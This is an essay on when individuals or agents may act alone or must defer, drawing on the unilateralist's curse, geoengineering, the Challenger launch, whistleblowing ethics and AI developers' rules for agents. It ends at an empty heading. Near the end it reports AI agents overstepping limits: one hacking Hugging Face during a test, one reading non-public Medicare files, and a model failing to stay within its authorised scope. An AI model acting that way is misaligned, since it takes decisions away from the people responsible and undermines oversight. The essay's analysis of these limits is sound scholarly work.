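
Hornbein, in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that the historical record favors people who act alone. The examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Hornbein thinks people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a particular act should point to the harm it would do.

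Most of these examples pose a problem for the principle of conformity but not for the responsibility condition. Petrov was the officer on duty, and his job was to assess the warning. Semmelweis imposed his rule in the clinic where he worked. Tubman and Schindler helped people who wanted their help, against others who had no right to hold them. The model doesn't fit those two cases well anyway, since it assumes everyone involved wants the common good, and slaveholders and Nazis did not.

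Some people who acted alone did great damage. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures because the successes were more spectacular, even if there were fewer of them.

The model gives an idea of how good the record would have to be. Suppose every project is worth either +1 or −1. Five agents who each act alone carry out 16 percentage points more of the good projects than a single decision-maker would, but 42 points more of the bad ones, so they do better only if good projects outnumber bad ones by at least 2.6 to 1. To do better than a majority vote among the same five agents, good projects would have to outnumber bad ones by about 18 to 1. In science and business, unlike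 in the cases of rabbits and the planet's temperature, the losses from a bad idea are often small and fall on the person who tried it, so acting alone can be worthwhile even with a much lower ratio of good ideas to bad.

Bostrom and colleagues share some of Hornbein's doubts. They concede that it is not at all clear that the principle would have done good in the past, and they find it embarrassing that it seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They offer two possible explanations. One is that people used to be so deferential that the curse usefully counteracted their deference, in which case removing it could make matters worse wherever people are still too deferential. The other is that humanity was lucky. Inventors and dissidents were in effect making one large bet on science, and it paid off, but winning does not make a foolish bet wise, and if it was luck, there is no reason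 to keep betting.

They are also uneasy about the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press in 1971, because most of the other officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that the vote might have to include people outside the government, many of whom would have wanted to know.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on for testing, even if others might be more cautious, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse is mainly a concern where there is a small risk of disaster, where regulation is weak or where a technology is new.

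Solar geoengineering meets all three descriptions. Even so, Armstrong doubts that one city would start a major project over the objections of the rest of the world, since governments usually negotiate such things. Lasting cooling would also be hard to achieve alone. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so anyone who wanted it would have to keep releasing gas while other countries tried to stop them. LSE researchers have examined what might happen if countries could also warm the planet back up. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. The model's assumption that one agent is enough therefore fits leaking a secret better than releasing sulphur. However, the negotiations Armstrong expected have made little progress. Green's *A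 Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* recounts that Switzerland tried and failed to get the United Nations to regulate geoengineering.

### When one refusal is enough

Requiring everyone's consent would guard against the curse, but it would also let a single party block something everyone else wants. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he has to stay.

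The same arithmetic applies to vetoes over a beneficial project. Suppose a project is worth +1 and any of five agents can block it. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, and their errors were independent, even a project worth +2 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of approval. Lower voting thresholds, such as those the European Union uses for many of its laws, avoid this by letting a large enough majority overrule the most pessimistic members.

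In practice, a government can forbid geoengineering only in its own territory. Bostrom and colleagues predicted that deferring to national laws would recreate the unilateralist's curse between nations, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. Make Sunsets moved its launches from a country that objected to one that hadn't decided whether to allow them. Its balloons were too small for the move to matter, but a larger company could do the same.

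### If nobody is responsible

The responsibility condition is ambiguous when nobody is responsible for a domain, such as the stratosphere. It could mean that an agent may affect only what it is responsible for, in which case nobody may deliberately change the stratosphere. But if it only requires agents to keep out of domains that others are responsible for, it allows anyone to do so.

The permissive version leads to the curse. The strict version is more attractive, at least for releases large enough to cool the planet, because these could also shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer. If a large programme stopped suddenly, temperatures could rise very fast. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment.

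A permanent ban, though, would oddly apply the condition only to people trying to influence the temperature. Power stations, farms and cars would go on warming the same atmosphere as a side effect, and nobody is responsible for their combined effect either. A ban might still be the best policy if deliberate cooling turned out to be more dangerous than the warming, but somebody would have to be in a position to judge this.

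The condition is therefore better read as forbidding large interventions until there is a body responsible for them. Governments can set one up without breaking the condition, because each may argue with the others and make promises about what happens on its own territory. Goodin holds that the members of a group must organise protection for the people who depend on them. This suggests that the countries that emit the most, and those able to cool the planet, ought to start, because they have the most power over everybody else. The body would need good information about the effects worldwide, including where the rain might fail, and a voting rule that stops any one optimist or pessimist from deciding alone. Even then, a treaty wouldn't bind a country that refused to sign.

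Small experiments need not wait for a treaty if their effects are negligible and the people nearby have agreed to them. The first Make Sunsets launches were small, but Iseman asked nobody in Mexico and didn't track the balloons, so he learned very little. A larger company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, quotes one of its founders as saying that governments should have every option ready. This fits the control reading as long as the company leaves the choice to governments. However, its investors presumably hope governments will pay to use the particles, not just to have them available, and the company has written its own rules for its research.

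In his announcement, Iseman expressed particular interest in launching from equatorial islands that climate change threatens to destroy. The government of such an island would be a harder case, since it is responsible for keeping its people alive and would have a much better claim to act than he does. If it cooled the planet, though, it would also change the weather for billions of people who had not agreed. It should certainly ask the other countries for a decision first, but it is hard to say how long it must wait if they never make one.

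## Speaking up when others decide: the Challenger launch

At NASA, the American space agency, responsibilities were clearly assigned. A space shuttle could fly only after each layer of management, from the contractors up to the head of space flight in Washington, had certified its part. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers who knew the part that failed had advised against launching, but the officials who gave final approval never heard about it.

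### The evening of 27 January

The shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, each built in segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint, a primary and a secondary, kept the hot gas inside. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

On the afternoon of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18 degrees Fahrenheit (−8°C) overnight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they met for an hour and agreed that this was far outside their experience. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told them to prepare a recommendation and to make sure that engineers, not managers, decided it.

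At 8:45 that evening, about thirty people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol specialist on the seals, described a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F, the coldest so far. Afterwards he had found coal-black grease between the two rings, which meant that hot gas had got past the primary ring. Cold rubber is harder, and he compared the problem to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The primary ring was likely to seal only in about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. If the cold slowed it beyond that, the secondary ring might not seal either.

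A flight at 75°F had also left soot behind the primary ring, which weakened Boisjoly's case. He answered that the cold flight had left much more, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. He had been trying to get better data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, still recommended not launching below 53°F.

Better evidence was available, but nobody had put it together. The discussion compared only the flights with damaged seals, some of which were warm. Investigators later added the undamaged flights. Of the 24 earlier launches, the four with the coldest joints had all shown damage, compared with three of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest.

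The managers at Marshall disliked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He remembered asking, more or less, whether he was supposed to wait until April.

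Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their photographs and sketches again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in the room agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

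Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that the boosters would fail, which he couldn't do.

In Florida, McDonald kept arguing. He said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and he warned about ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. The NASA managers told him that these were not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. At about 11:30 Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed the ships and the ice but not the O-rings.

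Aldrich and the launch director both testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts, but this may be too confident. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. He raised no objection, because he had also seen a fax in which Thiokol recommended the launch. Moore might have done the same unless someone had also told him that the engineers still disagreed.

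### Everyone in his place

Unlike the keeper of the hat, hardly anyone that night did another person's job. The engineers advised, and Thiokol's managers decided what Thiokol would recommend. Mulloy, who managed the boosters, settled a question about them and still maintained afterwards that it had been a matter for his level. Lucas didn't tell Aldrich or Moore about it, because he was outside the launch reporting channel. Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

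Some of this conduct is harder to defend as staying within one's role. NASA classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and Aldrich testified that the programme's rules required managers to bring critical problems to him. If so, Mulloy and Reinartz failed to do part of their own job.

Marshall's treatment of Thiokol is also open to question. McDonald told the Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. On the final-decision reading, Hardy met the responsibility condition because he left the recommendation to Thiokol. On the control reading, it matters whether Thiokol could have refused without losses it couldn't reasonably bear, and a company in its position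 may have doubted that it could.

Even with these exceptions, people respected the boundaries between offices fairly well, but the overview condition still wasn't met. Moore and Aldrich had authority over the whole shuttle but didn't know about the part that mattered most.

Aldrich listed several other channels at NASA that could have alerted him, including reviews of the seals the previous summer, reports of faults on earlier flights, and a budget request for new booster casings. The reviews and the budget request bypassed his office. The fault reports omitted the erosion because the booster managers did not class it as a fault.

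Extra routes for warnings help most when they fail independently. Suppose a warning has to get past three managers, each of whom passes on four out of five warnings. About half would reach the top, and a second, separate chain of three managers would raise this to about three quarters. But if the people at the bottom of both chains believe the problem is harmless, the second chain adds very little.

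### How the damage became normal

The Commission's report led many readers to believe that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she began her research believing this too and expected to use the launch as an example of misconduct. After more than a year in the archives, she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

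Mulloy had signed six consecutive waivers of a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the Commission took this to mean that he had ignored an order not to fly. But Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA required an extra review before launch, and that a waiver was the signed record of that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked one member of the Commission, appeared on the engineering charts for every part of the shuttle.

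Vaughan calls her own explanation the normalization of deviance. When engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flight came back safely, so the decision became a precedent, and the engineers accepted somewhat worse damage the next time. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written many of these analyses themselves. Tight budgets and schedules made it hard to stop flying for a redesign. Senior officials did not see the trend, because thick packets of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the highest.

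Vaughan also criticises the Commission for calling only the seven engineers who had opposed the launch, out of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference. She concludes that conformity caused the disaster. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but wasn't "of that grade structure".

This account explains better than the Commission's why Mulloy could sincerely believe the matter was settled. It is less convincing as a full explanation of that night. Boisjoly complained to Vaughan that she made the participants sound like puppets, and Judson Lovingood's conduct supports him. Lovingood was Reinartz's deputy at Marshall and worked under the same rules and pressures, yet he recommended telling Aldrich more than once that evening. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

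NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. Foam had also struck shuttles on earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan thinks the manager's predecessor might have said the same about O-rings. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a woman at a NASA lunch wept as she told Vaughan she couldn't believe they had done it again.

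### Too many hands

It is very hard to decide who deserves blame for Challenger, and how much. Mason pressed for a management decision, Lund changed his mind, and another manager, Joseph Kilminster, signed the fax. Mulloy argued against the engineers, Reinartz kept the dispute from Aldrich, and Moore approved the flight. If any one of them had acted differently, the shuttle might not have launched.

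In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejects two common answers. One blames whoever is at the top, here Moore, who didn't know. The other blames the organisation as a whole, and so treats Boisjoly and Reinartz alike.

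Thompson prefers to judge each person by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they did so willingly and with enough knowledge. By this standard, Reinartz bears considerable responsibility, because he knew about the objections and chose not to report them. Moore's approval was as much a cause of the launch as anything else, but he has the excuse of ignorance. That excuse is weaker if he should have noticed that news about the boosters wasn't reaching him. Lund is harder to judge because he knew the engineers' reasons better than any other manager but changed his mind under pressure from a customer and his own superior.

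Applying these tests takes a lot of information. In the experiments on shifting blame, everyone knew who had chosen what. Learning this after Challenger took a presidential commission, 160 interviews by government investigators and more than 122,000 pages of documents, and Vaughan still thought the result was wrong in important ways. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that the problem of many hands also makes failures harder to correct, since people can't easily repair a process if they don't know where it broke down.

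NASA had the clearly separated offices that are supposed to prevent this difficulty, and it had signatures too. Kilminster's signature identified him as the person who had vouched for the boosters and made him accountable. But a reader of the fax couldn't tell that the engineers behind it still disagreed, which was the fact Moore most needed.

### Deciding and speaking

On the control reading, Boisjoly was free to argue against the launch, as he did with his photographs, but not to stop it himself, for example by locking the launch pad. The engineers held back more than this reading requires. After Kilminster read out Thiokol's new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was in the room in Utah and still opposed the launch. His silence is easy to understand, because he had already made his case for hours and would have had to contradict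 his own managers in front of their customer. But Hardy testified that he would not have supported the launch if he had known how many of the engineers opposed it, and an engineer might have been able to tell him in one sentence.

Silence can also be a way of deciding. Reinartz and Mulloy kept the dispute from Aldrich, which ensured that he would not stop the launch because of it. If they had done this to get the launch they wanted, they would have controlled a decision that belonged to Aldrich and Moore. The evidence suggests, however, that they thought the matter was closed. The responsibility condition therefore needs a positive duty as well as a ban. Someone responsible for one part of a larger undertaking has to tell those responsible for the whole when experts on that part seriously disagree, even if he thinks he has resolved the disagreement.

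The more managers report under this duty, the less attention each report gets. Mulloy pointed out that his level dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich. Managers could reasonably send up only unresolved disagreements about parts whose failure would kill the crew, though more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters.

### Whose business is it?

Blaming someone to their face pressures them to explain themselves or apologise. Many philosophers think a person may do this only if the wrong is their business, a requirement they call the business condition. It is one of several conditions on having the "standing" to blame. In *Standing and Accountability*, Linda Radzik (2023) treats standing as a matter of who is eligible to blame, separate from how well they do it.

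In *Meddlesome Blame and Negotiating Standing*, Justin Snedegar (2024) describes a Thanksgiving dinner where your sister and her husband argue about their daughter, and he is a little unfair and unkind to her. You aren't close to the couple. Some people think you would be meddling if you told him off, and others don't.

Radzik defended the business condition in 2011 partly by appealing to the victim's interests. A wronged person may need to stand up for herself, and a bystander who rushes in to punish the wrongdoer can take that chance away from her. Amy McKiernan made a similar point in 2016 while defending the condition against Macalester Bell. She warned that a blamer without standing could make matters worse. For example, the husband might spend the evening placating you when he should be apologising to your sister.

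Bell argued in "The Standing to Blame" (2013) that philosophers should give up the idea of standing. Blame can teach a wrongdoer and defend the values he has ignored, and a stranger's blame may do both as effectively as a victim's. Bell could still explain why some blame seems meddlesome. Couples and friends make rules that exist only between them, and an outsider can't hold them to those rules.

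Bell is right that people who cite the condition often just want to avoid criticism. But the dinner example is a problem for her view. Being unkind to one's wife breaks more than a private rule, yet it may still be better for you to keep quiet.

Snedegar defends a narrower condition, which covers mainly blame to the wrongdoer's face and rests on privacy, intimacy and respect for the victim. These values leave many boundaries open, so the people involved can often set their own. For example, your sister may welcome your support or tell you to stay out of it, and either choice should be respected. More controversially, Snedegar gives some of this power to wrongdoers, for instance over how they spend their spare money. He admits that this invites abuse but answers that there are firm limits, so a violent husband can't make his violence a private matter by saying that it is one.

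On this account the NASA managers had no good reason to tell McDonald that the launch was not his concern. The launch decision was not a private or intimate matter, and the seven astronauts at risk couldn't speak for themselves because they didn't know about the dispute. McDonald was also warning the managers rather than blaming them. Patrick Todd, in *Let's See You Do Better*, extends standing to criticism in general and argues that people should criticise only what they could do better themselves. But Todd agrees that a critic's ability doesn't affect whether the criticism is correct, and the managers needed to know whether McDonald was right.

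The business condition therefore supports the responsibility condition less than one might expect. It protects people from outsiders' judgement in matters that are mostly their own, but it has little force when a decision endangers others.

### Going outside the chain

By midnight McDonald had argued with everyone he normally dealt with. He could still have called Aldrich directly, or a newspaper. Whistleblowing is taking a concern about wrongdoing or danger outside the usual chain of command, and philosophers disagree about when it is permissible and when it is a duty.

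In an influential account from the early 1980s, Richard De George argued that employees may go public if their company's product or policy threatens serious harm, they have told their immediate superior, and they have exhausted the company's internal procedures, going up to the board if necessary. They are obliged to go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm and is worth the risk.

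Boisjoly and McDonald clearly met the first two conditions. They hadn't approached Thiokol's board, but they could hardly have done so with the launch due in the morning. Their documents had just failed to convince a roomful of rocket engineers, though those engineers were not impartial. De George would probably have said that they were allowed to go public but not obliged to. His conditions protect a company from employees who are confident but wrong. They also excuse silence in cases like this one, where the evidence is worrying but incomplete and the loss would be irreversible.

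Michael Davis argued in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that this approach treats whistleblowers as rescuers who prevent harm and suffer little themselves, whereas real ones often suffer badly, rarely prevent the harm, and sometimes report wrongs such as fraud that injure nobody physically. Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his account, people must reveal what they have learned through their work if they belong to the organisation voluntarily and believe, justifiably and correctly, that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.

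Davis tested the theory on what Boisjoly did after the accident. NASA had not told the Commission about the teleconference. McDonald stood up at a closed hearing in February and revealed that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, and Boisjoly later gave evidence and handed over his memos. By then nobody could save the crew, so a duty to prevent the harm doesn't explain why Boisjoly should have spoken. Davis's theory does, because his silence would have helped his company mislead the investigators. Thiokol took both men off their usual work, which fits Davis's description of what happens to whistleblowers.

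Davis's theory works less well for the night before the launch, because it imposes a duty to go outside the chain of command only when there is wrongdoing. If Vaughan is right that the launch was an honest mistake, Boisjoly had no such duty under the theory, although the crew were in just as much danger. One could reply that risking lives on such weak evidence is wrong even when done sincerely, but then Boisjoly would have needed to resolve in one night a question that scholars still dispute.

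Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola take a third view in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019), arguing that reporting is an ordinary part of holding an office rather than a heroic exception. People in an organisation receive their powers under a mandate, and they owe one another an account of how they use those powers. When someone uses them in a way the mandate can't justify, the others have a duty to report it, normally inside the organisation first.

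Ceva and Bocchiola mainly address corruption and other abuses of power, so their view doesn't fit an honest mistake about rubber seals either, but it does fit the failure to tell Aldrich. Reinartz had the power to settle questions about the boosters, but the programme's rules apparently didn't let him keep a critical one to himself. If McDonald knew this, he would have had a duty to report it, even without proof that the launch was dangerous.

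The law has moved away from De George's order of steps. The European Union's Directive 2019/1937 protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, transport and the environment. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Member states must encourage people to use their employer's channel first if it can deal with the problem and they don't fear retaliation. But people who go straight to a public authority are still protected. They may go to the press if earlier reports have brought no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

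An engineer at a European aircraft maker who was as worried as Boisjoly could therefore telephone the safety regulator the same evening, without convincing anyone at work. The directive doesn't require her to call, and puts most duties on those who receive reports. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months what they have done about it. These deadlines are too long to help the night before a launch, but they address the more common problem of managers who don't answer.

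All these rules leave the decision with somebody else, so they are compatible with the control reading, but some add more to it than others. De George bases the duty on being able to prevent harm, as in Singer's pond example, so under his rule whistleblowing is an emergency exception. Davis stays closer to the responsibility condition because he asks people to answer for their own contribution, not for everything they might prevent. Ceva and Bocchiola need no exception because they see reporting as part of the whistleblower's own domain.

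Their account best preserves the condition, but it should cover serious danger as well as abuse of power, since the crew were no safer if the managers were sincere. It also applies only to people who hold an office, so it doesn't settle what a visitor who overheard the argument should have done, or whether AI agents should report wrongdoing. For the visitor, something like De George's exception still seems necessary.

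The duty to speak up is only a duty to inform someone who has the authority to act. Without that limit, employees could call any interference a duty of office. McDonald would have been doing his job if he had telephoned Aldrich, but not if he had cut the power to the launch pad.

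## Written limits on what AI agents may do

An AI agent is a system that can send emails, buy things or change files on a person's behalf, usually with a language model choosing the steps. Like McDonald, it can have important information about a decision that is somebody else's to make. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that develop such models, have published rules for these situations. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, rewritten on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's are in its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude.

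### Scope, side effects and unclear permission

Suppose a school gives Farah, who runs its kitchen, an agent to help with the paperwork. Under OpenAI's chain of command, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, the product's developer directs the model within them, and Farah directs it within whatever the developer allows. Anthropic ranks itself, "operators" and users in a similar order, though it tells Claude to refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously wrong.

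Both companies want the agent to stay within an authorised scope. For long tasks, OpenAI's October 2025 edition called for an agreement on which smaller goals the agent may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, whom it may contact and when it must stop to ask. Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious professional who does only what she has been asked and authorised to do. If she thinks her client is making a mistake, she says so but respects the client's decision.

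Suppose Farah asks the agent to tidy the kitchen's files on the school's shared drive, and the accounts office uses some of the duplicates it finds. OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from an agent's honest mistakes. The rule was then at "root" level, so neither developers nor users could waive it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition makes it a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. Users can generally override rules at that level.

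The change makes sense for side effects on Farah's own files, since she may decide that a backup isn't worth the trouble. It would be a mistake if it also let her accept side effects on the accounts office's files, because those are not hers to risk. OpenAI's other principles should prevent this, since they require the model to account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and consider the circumstances of everyone affected.

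Farah's instructions will often be unclear. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says an agent should fill in missing details itself rather than take such instructions literally, while carefully controlling its effects on the world. In an example Infobae takes from the new edition, a model comparing job offers may rely on the user's earlier remark that she likes predictable hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it.

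Anthropic gives more weight to the delay that asking causes. An agent that stops for every doubt may never finish a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, and should prefer steps that people can see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step. Under either company's rules, the agent should probably move the duplicates into a folder and tell Farah, without deleting anything.

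Anthropic also gives Claude guidance for when something blocks a task, such as a refused permission. Claude should be wary of arguments that the limit doesn't apply this time, and it may simply report that it can't do the task as specified.

### Why the agent should hold back

Anthropic's reasons for restraint are mostly versions of the overview condition. Claude often can't verify who is talking to it, see the wider situation or remember earlier conversations. It can't easily ask a trusted colleague or take a day to think. People may also feed it false evidence to provoke a drastic response. McDonald had worked on the boosters for years and knew everyone on the call, whereas an agent may know only what is in the files it has opened.

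Anthropic adds that all copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. A model that misreads a certain kind of invoice will do so in every office that uses it, while a person's error would affect only one office.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on human intentions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. It is unclear how much independence this allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

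The reasons based on limited context would be weaker if agents had better information. Anthropic accepts this and says it intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. The responsibility condition would still apply, because reading every document in the school would not put an agent in charge of the accounts.

### If the agent finds a fraud

While sorting invoices, the agent notices that the school has paid for a lot of meat that never arrived, and that Farah approved the payments. May it report her?

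OpenAI's October 2025 edition told models not to enforce law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. A model that came across an imminent danger to people could try to reduce it by talking to the user, but could not act on its own outside the conversation or go looking for dangers. If Mowshowitz is right that the two editions are similar, this has probably not changed much. The agent could therefore question the invoices and refuse to help with a fraud, but could not write to the police.

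Anthropic sets almost the same rule, but with more reservations. It says that reporting severe misconduct to an appropriate outsider, after exhausting other options, could in principle be compatible with safety. For now it wants Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes would do serious harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It admits that an exemplary professional might act differently. Claude may raise the concern, propose another course, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may also report a certain kind of problem if someone with the authority to do so has given it a channel for that.

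Serious fraud is rare, which strengthens the argument from mistakes. Suppose agents check the accounts of a million kitchens and one in 10,000 hides a fraud. If the agents catch 99 per cent of the frauds and wrongly suspect only 0.1 per cent of the honest kitchens, they will report 99 frauds and about 1,000 innocent kitchens. Only about 9 per cent of the reports will be right. In Farah's case, the supplier may have refunded the money after a phone call that left no trace in the files.

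These figures are a good reason not to let an agent freeze bank accounts or call the police, but a much weaker reason to keep it from reporting its suspicions at all. Hotlines for human whistleblowers also receive mistaken reports, and their staff check them before acting. The school could tell the agent to send suspicious invoices to the school's auditor. Reporting them would then be part of the agent's job, much as Ceva and Bocchiola think reporting an abuse of power is part of an office-holder's job.

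If the school hasn't done this, the rules can produce a bad result. Farah may be the only person the agent deals with, so raising the concern would alert the person who should not be warned. If the agent then refuses to process the invoices, she can process them herself. Anthropic asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and says that Claude's role should place many limits on intervening against harms it has not been asked to address. This is close to Williams's view and faces the same objection as Jim's refusal, because the agent avoids doing wrong itself while the school keeps losing money.

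### What agents did in 2026

The documents describe what the companies are aiming for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. It also links the update to growing scrutiny after one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test.

In another case in 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Deciding who may see the files is part of looking after them, so an agent that reads them without permission takes that decision away from the people responsible, even if it doesn't alter the files. The responsibility condition therefore has to cover access to information as well as changes to it.

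OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. One reason was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed in September 2026. The decision is some evidence that a developer can detect this problem before release and will sometimes shelve a release because of it. It also suggests that a developer can write a rule about scope and still train a model that doesn't reliably follow it.

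The school can withhold the password to the accounts, so that the agent can't delete them no matter how it interprets its instructions. An employer likewise would not rely only on the staff handbook. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue for this kind of protection, in which the surrounding software enforces the limits whether or not the model behaves well.

### Authority that can only shrink

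Limits are harder to enforce when agents pass work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) defines delegation as more than splitting up a task. The delegator also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles and boundaries clear, and needs some basis for trusting the other party.

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent. Suppose Farah's agent asks a second agent to compare freezer prices. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation, Farah's agent may pass on only the access the comparison requires, such as the supplier's catalogue, and must keep the school's payment details to itself. Anyone who then takes control of the second agent can reach only the catalogue. The permission should also end automatically if the second agent starts behaving suspiciously.

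Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, turn this into a rule that a computer can check. An agent may open a document only if three things are true:

1. A chain of delegations leads to the agent from a human user who may open the document.
2. The agent is currently working in a part of the organisation where such access is allowed.
3. The document falls within what the user delegated.

In their example, Bob has permission to view a folder of engineering designs and delegates that permission to an agent for one hour. The agent loses access when the hour ends, even if it hasn't finished. Bob can also forbid the agent to delegate the permission further, or allow it to do so only once.

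Under a similar rule in the law of representation, Vera could not bind Petra to more than Ruben was allowed to spend. Anthropic applies this rule to approvals. If another agent that lacks the authority to approve a payment tells Claude that a manager has approved it, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval and check it if the stakes are high.

Shrinking permissions leave two problems. First, someone has to decide whether one permission is narrower than another, and the answer isn't always obvious. For example, permission to edit menus is neither narrower nor wider than permission to read salaries. Ibrahim and Li leave these comparisons to each organisation. Second, an agent can misuse a permission it properly holds. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which an outsider tricks a program into using its valid access for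 the outsider's purposes. The school would still lose its money this way, even though each link in the chain would pass Ibrahim and Li's test.

Accountability is harder to pass down than authority. A company at the top of a long chain can't watch every agent at the bottom, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the one it delegated to and send a signed report upwards. The first agent then checks how well the second supervises the third. This keeps a record of who vouched for what, but a signed report can still leave out disagreement. The Thiokol fax was signed, and the people who received it couldn't tell that the engineers still disagreed.

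Tomašev and colleagues partly address this with an idea from management theory, the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that breaks no rule but seems odd in context. But an agent that questions too many requests is useless, and they don't say exactly how odd a request must be before an agent should question it.

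### Buying a freezer

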